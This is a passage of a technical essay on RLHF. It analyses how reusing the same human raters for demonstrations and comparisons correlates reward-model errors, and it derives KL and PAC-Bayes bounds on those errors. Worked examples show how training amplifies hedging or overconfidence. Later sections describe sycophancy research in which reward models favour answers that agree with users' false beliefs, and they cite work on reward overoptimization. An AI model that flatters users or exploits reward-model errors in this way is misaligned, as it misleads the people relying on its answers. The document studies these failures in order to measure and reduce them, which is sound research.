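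The two tasks can also interfere with each other. Beck and colleagues required some participants to type the right figure whenever they marked one as wrong. These participants marked fewer figures as wrong and accepted more errors than people who only clicked, though they also rejected fewer correct figures. A developer who asks raters to rewrite the answers they dislike may therefore learn of fewer bad answers, and the raters' judgments may differ from those of people who never write.

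### How much 40 raters can reveal

Individual error limits what a developer can learn from a small team, however many labels it produces. Suppose each rater gives m labels, each with variance σ², and any two labels from the same rater have correlation ρ. The sum of one rater's labels has variance mσ² + m(m − 1)ρσ². Dividing by m² gives the variance of that rater's average:

(σ²/m)·[1 + (m − 1)ρ]

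The term in square brackets is what survey statistics calls the design effect, the ratio of the actual variance to the variance if all the labels were independent. The effective number of labels is the real number divided by the design effect. In the four-part split, ρ is the share of the variation within a pool that comes from individual error rather than noise.

InstructGPT's comparison data covered 33,207 training prompts. If 40 raters had each ranked responses for an equal share, m would be about 830. If ρ is 0.1, a value chosen only for illustration, and each prompt counts as one label, the design effect is 1 + 829 × 0.1, or about 84, so the 33,207 labels are equivalent to about 396 independent ones. As m grows, the effective number approaches but never exceeds the number of raters divided by ρ, here 40/0.1, or 400. Doubling the labels from the same 40 people would therefore raise it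 only to 398, while spreading the original labels over 80 people would raise it to about 783.

With 396 effective labels, an estimate of how often raters prefer hedged answers would have a standard error of about 2.5 percentage points if the true rate were near 50%. With 33,207 independent labels, the standard error would be less than 0.3 points. This comparison applies to a single average, and the same team's labels could be much more informative for other purposes. A rater's taste for hedging does not indicate whether that rater can spot a wrong date, and the correlation between labels on unrelated matters may be close to zero.

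The result depends heavily on ρ, which, as Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk note, nobody has directly measured for RLHF raters. At ρ = 0.01, the effective number would be about 3,574 and the ceiling 4,000. Beck and colleagues estimated a design effect of only 1.25 from earlier annotations of emissions tables. If each person had labeled ten tables, that would imply a ρ of about 0.03. At 830 labels per person, the same ρ gives a design effect of about 24, so even a small correlation matters when a few people each do a lot of labeling.

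### Shared working conditions

Raters who work for the same vendor may also share a bias because of their working conditions. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk hypothesize that people who label under sustained strain, for instance after hours of violent or distressing material, may come to prefer answers that immediately comfort and validate the user over answers that move on to advice.

As an illustration with made-up values, if a fifth of the labels come from raters in a state that raises their chance of preferring the comforting answer by 15 percentage points, the average chance rises by 3 points. Collecting more labels does not reduce this shift, and optimization could amplify it. The shift would occur even if the raters' states were unrelated to one another. Shared conditions add a further problem because they correlate different raters' labels. If 1,000 raters gave one label each, with 200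 raters per workplace and a correlation of 0.1 between labels from the same workplace, their labels would be worth about 48 independent ones.

Most of the evidence for strain comes from content moderation and safety labeling, and there is little public evidence about people who rank responses. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose looking for preferences that drift during a working session, or that change for many raters at once when the vendor changes a policy. Stable preferences, after allowing for topic and changes in the instructions, would count against the hypothesis.

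The proposal concerns only comparisons. Strained raters might also write more comforting demonstrations, but developers usually collect demonstrations first, and strain can pass between the two stages, while beliefs about good answers usually last. Strain would affect both models mainly if its causes lasted through both stages.

### Raters who contradict themselves

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that inconsistent raters add systematic bias as well as random noise. They found many inconsistent ratings in existing data. One person scored the same exchange, a user's "Hello" and a chatbot's greeting, 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions. Another gave the maximum harm rating to a request for help sabotaging a nuclear reactor, then zero to an equivalent request in different words.

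For their main result, Ghafouri and colleagues used PluriHarms and grouped its requests by theme, such as self-harm or privacy. They measured how much each person's ratings varied within a theme, compared with a random selection of that person's ratings. The half of raters with less variation gave harm ratings 13 points higher than the other half on the 100-point scale. They report that removing the less consistent raters flips the majority harm label for 18.6% of prompts.

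That percentage looks too high. In the simulation in Li and colleagues' appendix, which drew five raters per prompt, the majority label changed for 17 of the 150 prompts (11.3%) when only the more consistent half voted, and for 11 when only the less consistent half did. The published figure is close to the sum of the two counts, 28 out of 150. They also chose the requests to include many borderline cases, where a majority of five flips easily, so ordinary safety data would probably show fewer changes.

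The measure of inconsistency is also questionable. Li and colleagues built their dataset from requests that ranged from harmless to clearly dangerous, so a single theme can contain both. A rater who gives 10 to a mild question about self-harm and 90 to a dangerous one is being discerning, but the difference would count as inconsistency under this measure. Some of the more "permissive" raters may simply have been better at telling the requests apart.

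Filtering raters for consistency would miss many of the errors they make both when they write and when they judge. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that a rater who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" passes every test of consistency. That rater would probably write long, informative demonstrations and prefer informative answers in comparisons. Removing erratic raters would leave this interpretation in both datasets and give it more weight.

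## What does a KL bound promise, and which step needs an independent reference model?

Developers can measure how far a trained model has moved from the reference model, and a KL bound uses that distance to limit the reward error e = r̂ − r*. They can't measure the error directly because it depends on the true reward r*, which is unknown. Most of the derivation holds regardless of who supplied the data, but the step that swaps the order of averaging over responses and raters requires a reference model that is independent of the reward model's errors.

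### From distance to error

The derivation starts from the Donsker–Varadhan inequality, which relates an average under one distribution to an average under another. For any number λ > 0,

E_π[e] ≤ (KL(π‖π_ref) + ln E_ref[exp(λe)]) / λ

Here E_π[e] is the average error over responses from the trained model, and E_ref is an average over responses from the reference model. The exponential gives extra weight to responses that the reward model badly overrates, and a larger λ increases that weight.

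Alquier (2021), in *User-friendly introduction to PAC-Bayes bounds*, gives a one-line proof. Multiply each response's probability under π_ref by exp(λe), rescale so that the probabilities add up to one, and call the result q. Writing out the definition of KL divergence gives

KL(π‖q) = KL(π‖π_ref) − λE_π[e] + ln E_ref[exp(λe)]

The left side is never negative, so rearranging gives the inequality. The two sides are equal when π = q. This q has the same form as the ideal RLHF solution, with the reward error in place of the learned reward. The worst model at a given distance is therefore one trained on only the reward model's errors.

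In the coin example, training raises the probability of "heads" from 50% to 90%, a distance of 0.37 nats. Suppose the reward model overrates "heads" by one point and scores "tails" correctly. The average error after training is then 0.9. The right side of the inequality is 0.99 at λ = 1 and 0.90 at λ = 2.2, where it equals the average error.

The same inequality holds over many prompts if both models receive the same ones. The KL term is then the average KL over those prompts, which is the quantity RLHF penalizes.

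### When the reward model is already fixed

Once a developer has trained a reward model, e is a fixed function of the prompt and response, and the only remaining randomness is which response a model writes. Mroueh (2024) works in this setting in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* and assumes that the reward is sub-Gaussian over the reference model's responses. A quantity X with mean zero is sub-Gaussian with scale σ if the average of exp(λX) is at most exp(λ²σ²/2) for every λ. Roughly, this means extreme values of X are no more common than for a bell curve with standard deviation σ.

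Under this assumption, training can raise the average reward by at most σ·√(2KL), which is about 3.2σ at a KL divergence of 5 nats. This limit applies to any training algorithm because it depends only on the reference model's responses and the KL divergence. Mroueh uses it to explain why Gao and colleagues saw learned reward grow roughly with the square root of KL divergence.

Applied to the error instead of the reward, the same argument gives

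E_π[e] ≤ E_ref[e] + σ·√(2KL)

This is true for any reward model, including one trained by the people who wrote the demonstrations. But it is hard to use because both E_ref[e] and σ, now the scale of the error over the reference model's responses, depend on the true reward. Mroueh faces the same difficulty when moving from learned reward to true reward, and has to make an assumption about the gap, for instance that the two never differ by more than a known amount.

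The sub-Gaussian assumption can also fail. Mroueh points out that a reward model's last layer usually doesn't bound its scores. For slightly heavier tails, the limit gains a term proportional to the KL divergence. For much heavier tails, there may be no useful limit, and *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) argues that a KL penalty does not protect against errors with such tails.

Suppose the reference model gives a certain response once in a million times and the reward model overrates it by 1,000 points. Raising its frequency to 1% increases the KL divergence by only 0.08 nats but adds 10 points to the average error. If the errors were sub-Gaussian with scale 0.5, an error that rare would be only two or three points.

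*Catastrophic Goodhart* also shows that if true reward and reward error are independent and both have light tails, and true reward has no upper limit, then weakening the penalty raises the average true reward without limit. Independence here concerns whether better responses tend to have larger errors, which is a different condition from the one that shared raters threaten.

### Treating the raters as a random draw

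Since developers can't calculate the error, they might make an assumption about the raters who caused it. They could treat the pool they hired for the comparisons as a random draw from many possible pools. The reward model might then overrate or underrate a given response, depending on which pool was drawn.

The assumption is that, given the reference model, the error of each response averages to zero over rater pools and is sub-Gaussian with scale s. (The level of the scores is arbitrary, so the developer first has to fix it by some convention.) The bound then takes four steps:

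1. For a single response, the average of exp(λe) over pools is at most exp(λ²s²/2). The same limit therefore holds after averaging over all the reference model's responses.
2. Swap the two averages. For each pool, take E_ref[exp(λe)], then average the results over pools. The total is the same, so it is still at most exp(λ²s²/2).
3. By Markov's inequality, a positive quantity exceeds 1/δ times its average with probability at most δ. With probability at least 1 − δ, the developer's own pool therefore has ln E_ref[exp(λe)] ≤ λ²s²/2 + ln(1/δ).
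4. Put this into the Donsker–Varadhan inequality and choose the λ that makes the right side smallest, which is √(2(KL + ln(1/δ)))/s.

The result is

E_π[e] ≤ s·√(2(KL + ln(1/δ)))

The developer has to choose λ before seeing the reward model, so the KL in this formula is a maximum fixed in advance. The bound then holds simultaneously for every model whose KL is within that maximum.

With s = 0.5, a budget of 5 nats and δ = 0.05, the best λ is about 8 and the limit is 2.0. So in 95% of draws, the trained model's average true reward is at most two points below its average learned reward. This guarantee is loose because a two-point lead is large under the Bradley–Terry model.

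The limit must cover every model within the budget because training chooses π after the raters finish, and chooses it to score well on their reward model, including where that reward model is wrong. If the developer had chosen π before hiring any raters, its average error would exceed 1.22 in at most 5% of draws. The KL term raises that limit to 2.0.

The bound on the average over pools has no ln(1/δ) term. It is s·√(2KL), or 1.58 for the same values. Training can come very close to this limit. Suppose the reference model spreads its probability over a huge number of equally good responses, and the reward model's errors on them are independent draws from a bell curve with standard deviation s. Then every preference the reward model has among these responses is a mistake, and ideal training to a distance of 5 nats produces an average error of about 1.58. The error can therefore be large even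 when an independent reference model makes the bound valid.

### The same argument in PAC-Bayes theory

Statisticians have used this argument for decades in PAC-Bayes theory, which studies how well a predictor will do on new data. ("PAC" stands for "probably approximately correct".) A learner starts with a prior, a probability distribution over possible predictors, then sees a sample of examples and chooses a new distribution, the posterior. A PAC-Bayes bound limits how much worse the posterior does on new examples than on the sample. The two settings correspond closely:

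| PAC-Bayes theory | RLHF |
|---|---|
| Predictor | Response |
| Prior | Reference model |
| Posterior | Trained model |
| Random sample of examples | Random draw of a rater pool |
| True loss minus loss on the sample | Learned reward minus true reward |

In the simplest bound that Alquier proves, the loss lies between 0 and C and the sample has n independent examples. With probability at least 1 − δ, for every posterior at once,

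true loss ≤ loss on the sample + λC²/(8n) + (KL + ln(1/δ))/λ

The proof follows the four steps above: it bounds one predictor's exponential average over random samples, averages over the prior, swaps the order of the two averages, and applies Donsker–Varadhan and Markov's inequality.

Alquier fixes the prior before the sample arrives, and the swap depends on this. Otherwise, a learner could memorize the sample, use the resulting distribution as both prior and posterior, and report a KL divergence of zero. The bound would then appear to show that memorizing had caused almost no overfitting.

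The condition allows an informed prior. *Data-dependent PAC-Bayes priors via differential privacy* (2018) explains that the prior must be independent of the sample but may depend on the distribution the sample comes from. *Conditionally Gaussian PAC-Bayes* (2021) notes that the prior must be independent only of the examples used to measure the posterior's loss, so a learner can train it on other data.

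An informed prior can make a bound much tighter. For neural networks that read handwritten digits, Alquier describes early bounds on the error rate of between 0.16 and 0.22, when the actual rate was about 0.03. Later work trained the prior on a separate part of the data, made other improvements, and reached a bound of 0.0279 for a network with a test error of about 0.02. In RLHF, a reference model fine-tuned on good demonstrations has a similar appeal, because it is already close to where training should end up, so the measured distance is small.

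Researchers have also applied PAC-Bayes methods to reinforcement learning, where the steps within an episode depend on each other. *PAC-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Trains Generalizable Policies* (Zitouni, Hennequin and colleagues, 2026) handles this dependence by bounding the exponential average with a result designed for such sequences. Its general bound still averages over the sample first and the prior second, an order that assumes the prior is independent of the sample. Handling dependence within the sample therefore doesn't remove the need for an independent prior.

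### The step that fails

Rivasplata, Kuzborskij and colleagues (2020), in *PAC-Bayes Analysis Beyond the Usual Bounds*, identify what the independence condition does. They prove a basic inequality that holds even for a prior built from the same sample. In RLHF terms, with probability at least 1 − δ,

λE_π[e] ≤ KL(π‖π_ref) + ln ξ + ln(1/δ)

Here ξ is the average over rater pools of E_ref[exp(λe)]. If the reference model depends on the raters, it changes from pool to pool along with e. *Generalization of Hamiltonian algorithms* (2024) gives a version that holds for every posterior at once. Both results are valid with shared raters, but the developer still has to bound ξ.

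This is easy if the reference model is independent of the comparison raters. The developer can then hold the reference model fixed and average each response's error over pools, which is the swap in step 2. If the same raters supplied both kinds of data, the reference model changes with the pool. Pools that overrate hedged answers also tend to produce reference models that hedge, so given a reference model that hedges, the average error of a hedged answer is above zero, and ξ can be larger than exp(λ²s²/2).

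For example, suppose hedged and plain answers are equally good. Half of all rater pools prefer hedged answers, and their reward models overrate hedged answers by half a point and underrate plain ones by half a point. The other half of the pools do the reverse. Each answer's error then averages to zero over all pools, with s = 0.5. Suppose also that a reference model gives its writers' favorite kind of answer 90% of the time, and that reinforcement learning raises the judges' favorite kind to 99%. The trained model's average error is then 0.49, whoever wrote the demonstrations.

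If the same pool writes and judges, training moves the probability of the judges' favorite from 90% to 99%, a distance of 0.07 nats. The average version of the bound, s·√(2KL), gives a limit of 0.19, well below the actual error of 0.49. If separate pools write and judge, half the time the reference model gives the judges' favorite a probability of only 10%, and training has to move it to 99%, a distance of 2.22 nats. The average distance is then 1.15 nats and the limit is 0.76, so the bound holds.

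Most of the error in the shared case predates reinforcement learning. The reference model's responses already had an average error of 0.40, and training added only 0.09. This is consistent with the inequality for a fixed reward model, which starts from E_ref[e] and gives a limit of about 0.59. It is a mistake to assume that the starting error averages to zero and then infer from a small KL divergence that the total error must be small.

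Using different prompts for the demonstrations and the comparisons does not make the swap valid. In an ordinary PAC-Bayes problem, separate examples are usually independent draws, so a prior trained on some of them is independent of the rest. In this bound, the random draw is of raters, and the same raters handle both sets of prompts. If one team writes answers about cooking and judges answers about history, the same taste for hedging can affect both.

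Rivasplata and colleagues control ξ for some priors built from the full sample, including priors that barely change when one example changes. A similar argument might work for the habits of individual raters if each of 40 people has only a small influence on the reference model. The argument would not work for a tendency that all 40 share, because the developer has only one pool and replacing it could change the reference model completely.

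### Adding the shared information back

The average version of the bound can be repaired using I, the mutual information between the reference model and the raters' shared tendencies, meaning those that can affect both the reference model and the reward model. Mutual information is itself a KL divergence. It measures how far the joint distribution of two quantities is from the one they would have if they were independent, with each keeping its own distribution, and it is zero when knowing one gives no information about the other.

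The repair comes from comparing two processes that produce a response. In the real process, one pool of raters influences both the reference model and the reward error, and the trained model generates the response. In an imaginary process, the reference model and the reward error come from unrelated pools, and the reference model generates the response. The KL divergence of the real process from the imaginary one is the sum of I, the mutual information between the reference model and the raters' tendencies, and the average of KL(π‖π_ref), which measures the change made in training.

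In the imaginary process the swap works, because the reference model reveals nothing about the reward error. If each response's error averages to zero over all pools and has scale s, the exponential average there is at most exp(λ²s²/2). Applying the Donsker–Varadhan inequality to the two processes, and again choosing the best λ, gives

average error ≤ s·√(2(KL + I))

The error and the KL divergence are both averages over pools. With s = 0.5 and KL = 5, the limits are:

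| I (nats) | Limit on the average error |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.58 |
| 3 | 2.00 |
| 20 | 3.54 |

The 2.00 at I = 3 matches the earlier 95% limit only because ln(1/0.05) happens to be almost exactly 3.

This repair directly applies the Donsker–Varadhan inequality and is not a published theorem about RLHF, though statistics has closely related results. *How much does your data exploration overfit?* (2015) studies analysts who look at many noisy estimates and report one. It bounds the bias in the reported estimate by the mutual information between the analyst's choice and the estimates. In RLHF with shared raters, the raters make part of such a choice when they write demonstrations, before any reward model exists, because the demonstrations determine which responses the reference model is more likely to produce.

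Suppose shared tendencies are independent yes-or-no leanings, such as for or against hedging, with both directions equally likely. Each leaning that the reference model fully reveals adds ln 2, or about 0.69 nats, to I, so 3 nats corresponds to a little over four leanings and 20 nats to about 29. In the hedging example, I is 0.69 nats, so the sum of KL and I is 0.76 and the corrected limit is 0.62, which is above the actual error of 0.49.

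The example also shows that a reference model can move closer to the raters' tastes without reducing the total, because the mutual information rises as the distance falls. In PAC-Bayes theory, a prior that depends on the data can sometimes reduce the total. *On the role of data in PAC-Bayes bounds* (2020) shows that when the best possible prior uses part of the sample, the expected KL term is a conditional mutual information, which counts only what the posterior reveals about the rest of the sample. This is valid because the loss in the bound is measured only on the rest. When the same raters write demonstrations and judge outputs, no part of their influence is held out in this way, since the tendencies that shaped the reference model also shape the reward.

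The corrected limit is an average over rater pools, so it may not hold for the one pool a developer has hired. A developer also can't calculate it directly because, as Alquier notes, mutual-information bounds depend on the unknown distribution of the data. Using one requires a separate upper limit on the information, which here would mean knowing how reference models vary across rater pools that nobody hired.

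The quantity I may also be too large or too small for this purpose. If the reference model's outputs reflect its raters' liking for semicolons, but semicolons don't affect the reward model's scores, I increases and the error doesn't. I may be too small because the derivation assumes that the raters' tendencies are the only link between the reference model and the reward error. A reward model that starts as a copy of the supervised model, as Meta's did, may share other errors with it, and this quantity would have to include those too.

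### Errors that every pool makes

The correction does not address population-wide error, because a tendency shared by every pool carries no information about which pool the developer hired. If every available pool overrates answers that agree with the user, that bias adds nothing to I.

In this case, the assumption that errors average to zero fails even with separate rater pools. In PAC-Bayes theory, the assumption holds almost automatically because the sample comes from the same distribution that defines the true loss, so the average loss over many samples is the true loss. RLHF has no such guarantee, since what developers want may differ from the average opinion of all the raters they could hire.

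If a(x, y) is the error that all pools share for a given response, the bound for independent pools becomes

E_π[e] ≤ E_π[a] + s·√(2(KL + ln(1/δ)))

If every pool overrates agreeable answers by one point relative to all others, and the trained model gives agreeable answers 80% of the time, the limit of 2.0 in the earlier example rises to 2.8.

### A bound that shared raters leave valid

Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, avoid the random draw of raters altogether. They compare the score that a developer measures on a finite set of prompts and sampled responses with the same objective under the true reward. Their bound on the gap has three parts, one for limited sampling, one for the common practice of clipping extreme values in the KL estimate, and one for reward error. The third part is

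|E_π[e]| ≤ C·√(E_train[e²])

E_train is an average over the prompts and responses used to collect comparisons, where the responses are assumed to come from the reference model. The square root is the reward model's root-mean-square error against the true reward. C, a coverage coefficient, measures how far the trained model's responses have moved from those in the comparison data.

Suppose the prompts stay the same, and let w be the ratio of a response's probability under π to its probability under π_ref. Then E_π[e] = E_ref[w·e], which is at most √(E_ref[w²])·√(E_ref[e²]) by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, and the first factor is C. The proof doesn't average over raters or assume that errors cancel out, so the result holds even if the same people wrote and judged everything, and it covers population-wide errors.

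Tang and colleagues use a prior in another part of their analysis, where a developer can choose among trained models after seeing the evaluation results. That prior is a distribution over model parameters, and it must be independent of the evaluation prompts and sampled responses. The reference model is fixed throughout, so shared raters don't violate this condition either.

The limit from Tang and colleagues is weaker at large KL distances. The average of w under π is at least exp(KL), so the coverage coefficient is at least exp(KL/2), which is about 12 at 5 nats. They put rewards on a scale from 0 to 1, where no average error can exceed 1, so at 5 nats their limit is informative only if the root-mean-square error is below about 0.08. The limit for independent raters grows only with the square root of the KL distance, but it needs the sub-Gaussian assumption, which theirs doesn't.

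In the hedging example, when the same pool writes and judges, C is about 1.04 and the true root-mean-square error is 0.5, so the limit is 0.52, just above the actual error of 0.49. A developer would have to know the true root-mean-square error to calculate this limit. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that this error is defined against the true reward, which preference labels typically don't reveal.

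A developer might estimate the reward model's error anyway by checking the model against new comparisons from the same raters. But these raters also like hedging, so they would agree when the model scores hedged answers higher. If the check suggested an error of 0.05, the calculated limit would be 0.05, about a tenth of the actual error. The formula would be correct, but the error estimate put into it would be too low. The coverage coefficient wouldn't reveal the problem either, since it would be 1.04 with shared raters, compared with about 3.1 if separate writers had leaned toward plain answers.

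## How large can the effect be, and can sharing raters ever reduce it?

A bound limits how large the error could be, while the formula for the ideal solution, π ∝ π_ref·exp(r̂/β), gives the error that training would produce. In the example below, sharing raters raises the proportion of answers in which a model hedges from about a quarter to almost two-thirds. Most of that difference exists before reinforcement learning begins, so the recorded KL divergence mostly does not include it.

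### The hedging example in numbers

Suppose hedged and plain answers are equally good, but the raters who judge the comparisons like hedging, so the reward model gives every hedged answer a bonus of β. If the answers are otherwise alike, training multiplies the reference model's odds of hedging by exp(β/β) = e, or about 2.718.

If independent writers supply the demonstrations and hedge in 10% of them, the reference model's odds of hedging are 1 to 9, or 0.111. Training raises the odds to 0.302, a probability of 0.302/1.302, or 23.2%. If the raters who judge the comparisons also write the demonstrations, and hedge in 40% of them, training raises the odds from 0.667 to 1.812, a probability of 64.4%.

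The KL divergences, calculated as in the coin example, are:

- From 10% to 23.2%: 0.232·ln(0.232/0.1) + 0.768·ln(0.768/0.9) = 0.073 nats
- From 40% to 64.4%: 0.644·ln(0.644/0.4) + 0.356·ln(0.356/0.6) = 0.121 nats
- From 10% to 64.4%: 0.644·ln(0.644/0.1) + 0.356·ln(0.356/0.9) = 0.870 nats

A developer with shared raters would record the trained model as 0.121 nats from the developer's own reference model. The same trained model is 0.870 nats, about seven times as far, from the reference model that the independent writers would have produced.

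A bonus of β can reflect a weak preference. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) reports experiments with β at 0.1, 0.5 and 1. A bonus of that size means that raters choose a hedged answer over an equally good plain one 73% of the time at β = 1, but only 52.5% of the time at β = 0.1. Halpern and colleagues warn more generally that when the penalty is weak, a small gap in reward can shift a lot of probability.

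The example assumes that raters favor hedged answers, as InstructGPT's raters were suspected of doing. But *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites several later studies in which raters were biased against expressions of uncertainty and reward models favored confident answers. Today's shared raters may therefore be more likely to produce an overconfident model than one that hedges. The calculation is the same with "confident" in place of "hedged".

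### Level and slope

The final error has two parts. The level effect is the error already in the reference model's responses before reinforcement learning. The slope effect is the error that optimization adds.

To find the slope, write t = 1/β, so that a larger t means stronger optimization, and let π_t be the ideal solution at that strength. For a single prompt:

1. The logarithm of a response's probability is ln π_ref(y) + t·r̂(y) − ln Z(t). Its derivative with respect to t is r̂(y) minus the derivative of ln Z(t).
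2. Z(t) is the sum of π_ref(y)·exp(t·r̂(y)) over all responses, so the derivative of ln Z(t) is the average reward under π_t.
3. The probability of each response therefore changes at the rate π_t(y)·(r̂(y) − E_t[r̂]). Responses that score above the current average become likelier, and the rest become rarer.
4. Multiplying by e(y) and adding up over responses gives E_t[e·r̂] − E_t[e]·E_t[r̂], which is the covariance of the error and the reward.

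In symbols,

dE[e]/d(1/β) = Cov(e, r̂)

where the covariance is taken over responses from the current model, not the reference model. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove the same identity for any bounded measure of behavior. (Their β is the inverse of the one used here.) With many prompts, the slope is the average of the covariances within each prompt.

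Adding up the slope from no optimization to the chosen strength gives the total:

E_π[e] = E_ref[e] + ∫₀^(1/β) Cov_t(e, r̂) dt

Shared raters can change the first term by writing demonstrations that contain the error. They can also change the second, because their demonstrations train the reference model, which determines which responses can be reweighted.

The learned reward is the true reward plus the error, so Cov(e, r̂) = Var(e) + Cov(e, r*). If errors are uncorrelated with true quality, the second term is zero and the slope is the variance of the error among the current model's responses. This variance is never negative, but it shrinks toward zero as the responses' errors become more alike.

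### When sharing reduces amplification

In the hedging example, the rate of hedging, p, grows in proportion to p(1 − p). This is largest at 50% and small near 0% and 100%. A third case, in which the shared raters hedge in 90% of their demonstrations, shows what happens near the top:

| Reference model hedges | Trained model hedges | Rise | Recorded KL | KL from the 10% model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
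| 10% | 23.2% | 13.2 points | 0.073 | 0.073 |
| 40% | 64.4% | 24.4 points | 0.121 | 0.870 |
| 90% | 96.1% | 6.1 points | 0.026 | 2.051 |

So sharing raters can reduce amplification. The 90% model gains less than half as much hedging as the 10% model. Both models' hedging rates initially rise at the same speed, because 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.9 × 0.1, but the rise speeds up as the 10% model approaches 50% and slows as the 90% model moves further from it. If the shared raters hedge more often than the independent writers, a bonus of β produces a smaller rise than the writers' 13.2 points only when the shared raters hedge more than 76.8% of the time. The 40% case is close to the worst for amplification, since no starting rate gives a rise of more than 24.5 points with this bonus.

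This is a weak argument for sharing raters, because the 90% model ends up hedging almost always. That model also has the smallest recorded KL of the three, but its KL from the model the independent writers would have produced is nearly 80 times as large.

Sharing raters would reduce the total only if the raters wrote against their own tastes. If raters who like hedged answers hedged in only 5% of their own demonstrations, the trained model would hedge 12.5% of the time, compared with 23.2% under the independent writers. Such a mismatch is more plausible for length than for errors of belief, because raters who like long answers may still write short ones to save time.

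### Why a stronger penalty does not remove the shared error

Raising β while the reward model stays the same weakens optimization. The next table keeps the hedging bonus fixed and varies the penalty:

| β compared with the bonus | Reference at 10% | Reference at 40% | Reference at 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 45.1% | 83.1% | 98.5% |
| Equal | 23.2% | 64.4% | 96.1% |
| Twice | 15.5% | 52.4% | 93.7% |
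| Ten times | 10.9% | 42.4% | 90.9% |
| No limit | 10% | 40% | 90% |

As β grows, the slope effect disappears and the trained model approaches the reference model, including its bias. If the reference model hedges 40% of the time and the reward model favors hedging, no value of β brings the trained model's hedging rate below 40%. Strong penalties also reduce the benefits of training. When Ouyang and colleagues raised the KL coefficient to stop InstructGPT's scores on public benchmarks from falling, its reward on held-out prompts fell significantly, and scores on two of the benchmarks never fully recovered.

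Judges other than the writers could correct the reference model. If the writers hedge 40% of the time but the judges dislike hedging, and the reward model subtracts β for it, training lowers the rate to 19.7%. If the KL penalty is doubled and the deduction stays the same, the rate falls only to 28.8%. A strong KL penalty is useful when the reward model is worse than the reference model, but harmful when the reward model would have fixed the reference model's mistakes, which is less likely with shared raters.

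Xiao and colleagues reach a related conclusion. For two responses, they write the ideal solution as a product of the reference model's preference and the reward model's preference, so the reference model's bias remains even if the reward model represents human preferences perfectly. They also show that replacing KL divergence with another f-divergence does not remove the bias. Their alternative method rewards varied output instead of closeness to the reference model. The simplest version made one small model's text close to meaningless, so they brought the reference model back to identify normal-looking responses. Even removing the reference model's influence completely would not fix the reward. With β = 1, a hedging bonus of 1 and one answer of each kind, a model that matched the raters' preferences exactly would hedge 73% of the time, whoever wrote the demonstrations.

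Shapira and colleagues aim their correction at the slope. They penalize the unwanted behavior just enough to stop training from making it more common, and they prove that, of all models that meet this condition, the resulting model is the closest in KL divergence to the one ordinary RLHF would produce. In the hedging example, the required penalty is β, which cancels the bonus. The trained model then hedges 40% of the time, like its reference model, a rate the method treats as acceptable.

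The slope effect can also become a level effect if a developer trains in rounds and measures each round's KL divergence from the previous round's model. Starting from 10%, with a bonus of β in each round, hedging rises to 23.2%, then 45.1%, then 69.1%. The divergence measured in each round is at most 0.12 nats, but the final model is 1.00 nats from the original. Meta's six rounds for Llama 3 were more complicated because each one fine-tuned the pretrained model again, though on answers from earlier chat models.

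### Does the starting level mean anything?

One objection is that rewards have no absolute level. A developer can add a constant to every score, as Ouyang and colleagues did for InstructGPT, and so give the reference model any average error. On this view, the level effect only reflects an arbitrary choice of constant, and only the improvement over the reference model matters.

The objection is right that the error's numerical value depends on the choice of constant. The calculations above used an error of zero for plain answers and β for hedged ones, so the reference model, which hedges 40% of the time, had an average error of 0.4β. Subtracting 0.4β from every score changes the error to −0.4β for plain answers and 0.6β for hedged ones. The reference model's average error is then zero, and the trained model's falls from 0.644β to 0.244β. The difference between the two averages is 0.244β whatever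 constant is subtracted, and this difference is the slope effect.

A developer choosing between releasing the trained model and its reference model needs to know how much the reward model overstates the improvement. The overstatement is 0.132β with the independent writers, 0.244β with raters who hedge 40% of the time, and 0.061β with raters who hedge 90%. If only this overstatement matters, sharing raters helps when they hedge 90% of the time.

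But users are affected by the answers they receive, however much those answers improve on the reference model's. With shared raters, the trained model hedges in 64.4% of its answers. If hedging in fact lowers an answer's value to users by a small amount c, and the reward model still gives it a bonus of β, the average loss is 0.644c with shared raters and 0.232c with independent writers. Adding a constant to the scores changes neither the hedging rates nor the losses.

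The level also matters when a developer compares models with different reference models. On a common scale, the shared-rater model's error exceeds the independent-writer model's by 0.412β, and the constant cancels out. The reference models account for 0.3β of this difference, and extra amplification accounts for 0.112β. If the developer instead sets each reference model's score to zero separately, the comparison leaves out the 0.3β. The shared raters' typical demonstration then becomes the standard, and an equally good set of answers with no hedging scores 0.4β below it.

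The same problem can affect the bound for independent raters, which assumes errors are measured so that each response's error averages to zero over rater pools. Moving the zero point for one pool after seeing its demonstrations makes the bound apply to the trained model's improvement instead of its quality.

### Evidence from sycophancy

Shapira and colleagues developed their analysis to explain sycophancy, which they define as agreeing with a user's false belief. They give an exact version of the odds rule for any behavior that a response either has or lacks. For sycophancy, the odds of agreeing are multiplied by the average of exp(r̂/β) over the reference model's responses that agree with the user, divided by its average over those that correct the user. In the hedging example this ratio was e because the two kinds of answer differed in reward only by the bonus.

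Under weak optimization, the direction of change depends only on which group has the higher average reward. The difference between the two averages equals the average log-odds with which raters prefer an agreeing response to a correcting one, if the raters' choices fit the Bradley–Terry model and the data are unlimited. Log-odds give great weight to lopsided comparisons. Suppose 95% of agreeing responses beat a correcting response 60% of the time, while the other 5% are so bad that they win once in 10,000 comparisons. Raters then prefer the agreeing response 57% of the time overall, but the average log-odds are slightly negative, so weak optimization makes agreement rarer.

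Strong optimization can reverse the direction of the effect, because exponential weighting gives rare responses with very high scores a large influence. In one of Shapira and colleagues' constructions, every agreeing response scores 1, while correcting responses usually score 0 but occasionally score much higher. If 1 in 100 correcting responses scores 10 and the rest score 0, training at β = 10 raises the odds of agreement by about 9%, while stronger optimization at β = 1 divides them by about 81. The slope at the reference model therefore does not reliably predict the effect of heavy training.

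Shapira and colleagues tested how often public reward models favor agreement with a user's mistaken belief. They added a mistaken belief to each of a set of factual questions. For every prompt, they generated 64 responses under an instruction to agree and 64 under an instruction to correct the user, then scored them with the reward models. Agreeing responses had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of prompts. The share was slightly higher when the user challenged the model's first answer than when the user suggested a wrong answer at the start.

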